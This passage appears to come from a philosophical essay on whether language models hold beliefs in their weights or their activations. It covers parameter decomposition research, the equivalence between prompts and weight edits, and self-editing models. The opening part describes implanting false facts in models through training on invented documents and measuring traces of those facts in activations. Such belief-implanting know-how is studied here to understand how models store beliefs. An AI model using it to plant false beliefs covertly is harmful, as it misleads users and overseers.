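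The weight changes that carry a false fact can be added and removed separately. Anyone who keeps a copy of the old weights can subtract them from the new ones to get a table of these changes, and subtracting that table from the new weights restores the old model exactly. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) takes a table like this, made by further training, and adds it to a later version of the same model. Slocum and colleagues found that they could add a false fact with a change to each weight table that was just the product of two lists, as in a ROME edit, if they trained ten times as long. But they added more than one belief at a time, because each fact came with a story several paragraphs long, much as Egan would expect if beliefs come and go in clusters.

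The demand that a belief can be idle is the hardest to meet. Slocum and colleagues took models trained only on the invented documents and compared their activations on 2,000 samples of ordinary web text with those from before the training. The average difference carried information about the implanted fact, although the samples were unrelated to that fact. Mixing web pages into the training reduced this effect. Even a model without the effect would leave Clouseau's question open. Comparing a model that has a false fact with one that lacks it can show whether the fact made a difference, which is Clark's test, but not which of two stored facts was at work on a given occasion when either would have been enough.

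### Splitting the weights into parts

Answering that question requires dividing a trained network's weights into parts and identifying which ones it used. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) proposed a method for this, called parameter decomposition, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. Their hypothetical example is a network that uses one mechanism to store the knowledge that the sky is blue. The mechanism may be spread over many units and layers, but they contend that it is still a single direction in weight space. Removing it should change the network's output when it uses this fact, but not otherwise. Ramsey, Stich and Garon could not rule out this kind of hidden storage.

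The parts must meet three conditions:

- They add up to the network's actual weights.
- As few of them as possible are needed for any one input.
- Each part is as simple as possible.

The rose and steak network shows why all three matter. Here are four ways to split its weights:

| Way of splitting | Number of parts | Needed for the rose | Needed for the steak |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 1 | 1 | 1 |
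| One part per non-zero weight | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| One part per smell unit | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Rose table and steak table | 2 | 1 | 1 |

All four options add up to the right weights. The second condition rules out splitting the table by weight or by smell unit, and the third rules out leaving it whole. That leaves the two memories, although they cancel each other out at half the connections.

Braun and colleagues searched for such parts automatically. For each input, their program estimates how much each part contributes, keeps only the parts that contribute most, and adjusts them until they reproduce the network's output. They tested it on small networks where they knew the right answer. One network compressed its input features into fewer hidden units and then reconstructed them, so every hidden unit served several features. The program found one part for each feature, with a small error.

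This method took too much compute and was too unstable for larger networks. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made it more practical by training a second network to predict how important each part is for a given input. It then weakened the unimportant parts by random amounts to check that the output stayed the same.

Random checks can miss cases where removing a particular combination of parts does damage. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore added a search for the most damaging combination. They applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights and found about 10,000 active parts. The model needed an average of 205 of these at each position in a text. The parts tended to be active on recognisable kinds of input. One pair, for example, detects "it" followed by a form of "to be". The researchers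 also rewrote by hand some parts involved in predicting emotion words, and this changed the model as intended.

The split is far from exact. With only the parts marked as important, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after roughly a tenth of its training. Removing the supposedly idle parts wasn't always harmless either. When researchers searched for a damaging combination, the divergence between the two models' predictions was 0.8 after 20 rounds and 25 after 160 (identical predictions would give zero). Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition need not withstand every such attack, but this makes "idle" a matter of degree.

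Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, extended the approach to larger models. They point out that the same weights can be split in many ways and that the weights alone do not determine which split describes what the model does. They therefore tie each part to an activation feature that the part reads or writes. For GPT-2 small, they split all 72 weight tables at once into 442,368 parts. One part in layer 7 responds to names such as NBC and Fox and passes its result to another part that promotes features for news in general.

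In Qwen-3-8B, a model with eight billion weights, researchers split a single table of weights into parts. A judge saw four texts on which one part was active and a fifth on which a different part was active, and had to pick the odd one out. The judge was right 57% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing and 22% for parts found by the method of Bushnaq and colleagues. Removing selected parts changed a chosen feature 6.7 times as selectively as removing random parts did.

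Most of the parts found so far deal with grammar or broad associations. None is the stored knowledge that the sky is blue, and parts this small may turn out to be pieces of such knowledge. The results do show that weights that look inseparably mixed can have parts that a network uses separately.

### Cause or background condition

Suppose researchers did find a part that stores one belief, used on some inputs and idle on others. Each part in the newer methods is the product of two lists: a list r that it reads and a list s that it writes. If the incoming activation state is a, the part adds

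(r · a) s

to the result, where r · a multiplies the two lists value by value and adds up the products. For the rose table, r is a quarter of the sight of the rose and s is its smell. If a is the sight of the steak, r · a is zero and the part adds nothing.

A part of the weight table stays the same whether or not the network uses it, and only the activation state differs. Similarly, in a house with several doorbells, each wire stays in place whether or not anyone presses its button. This suggests that a part is a background condition, although a much more specific one than the whole weight table, just as the wire to the back door is a condition for one bell while the power supply is a condition for all of them.

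On Woodward's account, the difference between a cause and a background condition matters less than it seems. Changing the part of the weights in question changes the output on some inputs, so that part is causally relevant to those outputs. The old objection to weights was that the network uses all of them for every input, so citing one stored belief couldn't explain any particular output. A part that the network uses only for questions about the sky would avoid this objection even if we called it a background condition.

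We could also improve Litch's joint state by combining an activation state with only the parts of the weights it engages, rather than with all the weights. Learning something trivial would then no longer replace every belief, because it would leave most parts unchanged. An occurrent belief might be an activation state together with a part it engages, and a standing belief might be the part alone.

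But "engaged" needs a definition, and Bushnaq and colleagues use two. A part is causally important if the network needs it to produce its output. This is close to Clark's test and has trouble with the same cases. In the small network M, either weight was enough for the answer that bread with butter is safe. If we compare only the answers, the rule requires one of the two weights to count as important, since removing both changes the answer, but nothing determines which. (Language models produce probabilities, so if each part raised the probability of the answer, both would count.)

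The other definition measures how strongly the incoming activations match what the part reads, whether or not the result affects the output. This is closer to what people ordinarily want to know about Clouseau. If his beliefs about the train and the hotel were separate parts, the size of r · a for each would show which of them his thoughts had engaged, even if either would have led him to the butler. For Network A, nobody could say what such a question meant. Researchers can now investigate whether larger networks store beliefs in parts of this kind.

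Goodfire, where several of the researchers work, describes a model's activations as its "thoughts" and its parameters as "neural code". On that description the parts belong to the program and not to the thoughts, but the method does not require this. The same part could be both code, because it transforms activations, and a stored belief, because what it does depends on one fact.

### A prompt described as a change of weights

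The contrast between weights and activations is less sharp than it looks. *Learning without training* (2025) proves that a prompt, which changes only the activations, has the same effect on a transformer layer as a small change to the weights of the layer's feed-forward network.

The central step is short. Suppose a token would arrive at the feed-forward network with the activation state x if there were no earlier text, and that attention to the earlier text adds d. The first weight table W then produces W(x + d), which is Wx + Wd. To get the same result from x alone, we need a new table:

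W_new = W + (Wd) xᵀ / |x|²

Multiplying this by x gives Wx + Wd, as required. It is the formula for the simplified ROME edit again, with x as the key and W(x + d) as the value. (In a full transformer layer, d also reaches the output by a route that bypasses the feed-forward network, so the exact result adds a second correction.)

A single unit with weights (2, 1) receives 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5 when the token has x = (1, 0) and the earlier text adds d = (0, 3). Without that text, the unit would need the weights (5, 1) to receive 5. If the next token has x = (0, 1) and the same d, the unit receives 4. Without the earlier text, the weights (5, 1) would give only 1 for that token, so it would need the weights (2, 4). Every position therefore requires its own imaginary weights. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the result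 to positions before the last one, to later layers and to more realistic transformers.

No computer calculates these new weights while the model runs. The model's real weights stay the same, and the earlier text affects the answer through d, an activation state. An experimenter can change the answer by altering d but has no second set of weights to alter. A model given a fact in its prompt therefore does not acquire a new weight state with that content.

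The result is still a problem for the view that weights and activations have different kinds of content just because they play different mathematical roles. On a single step, a fact in the prompt and a fact in the weights can have exactly the same effect. They differ in how long they last and what else they affect. For example, in *Believe It or Not*, both a prompt and training changed the models' estimates of a bakery's budget, but the trained facts stood up much better to argument.

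### Weights that change during use

Some language models' weights change while the model is running. *Continual Learning in Transition*, for example, describes models that keep training on a text as they read it. For these models, Litch's premise that patterns of weights do not cause one another needs to be re-examined.

A simple rule for such a model would apply the formula for ROME's edit at every token, with k and v computed from the text. A unit with weights (1, 0) that received the key (0, 1) and the value 1 would move to the weights (1, 1). If it received the key (1, 0) and the value 0, it would move to (0, 0). Weight states would then follow one another at every step, as activation states do, but the old weights alone would not determine the new ones, because k and v are activation values. By Litch's reasoning, the joint state of weights and activations is therefore the better candidate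 here, as in any network that is still learning.

The causal-law criterion requires the content of one weight state to help explain the content of the next, so mere succession isn't enough. The model in *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* passed through twenty weight states as it learned twenty facts. But the experimenters' list set the order of the facts, and what the model had learned from the third fact did not lead it to the fourth.

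In a better case, a model reads that the bakery is north of the bank, and its weights store this. Later, without the first text, it reads that the bank is north of the church. If its weights then also store that the bakery is north of the church, which neither text stated, the earlier stored fact has helped to produce a new one. To check this, an experimenter could change the stored fact to say that the café is north of the bank, show the model the same second text, and see whether the weights now store that the café is north of the church. The model would also have to store the conclusion, not just work it out when asked.

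Such a change would pass through activations, since the old weights can affect the new ones only through what the model computes from the text. It could still fall under a mental causal law, because a person's old belief also usually leads to a new one by coming to mind. The model in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* could work this way, since its present weights affect the activations that determine how it edits them. If the edits follow from what the weights already store, then weight states in that model take part in mental causal laws, with activation states as the steps between them.
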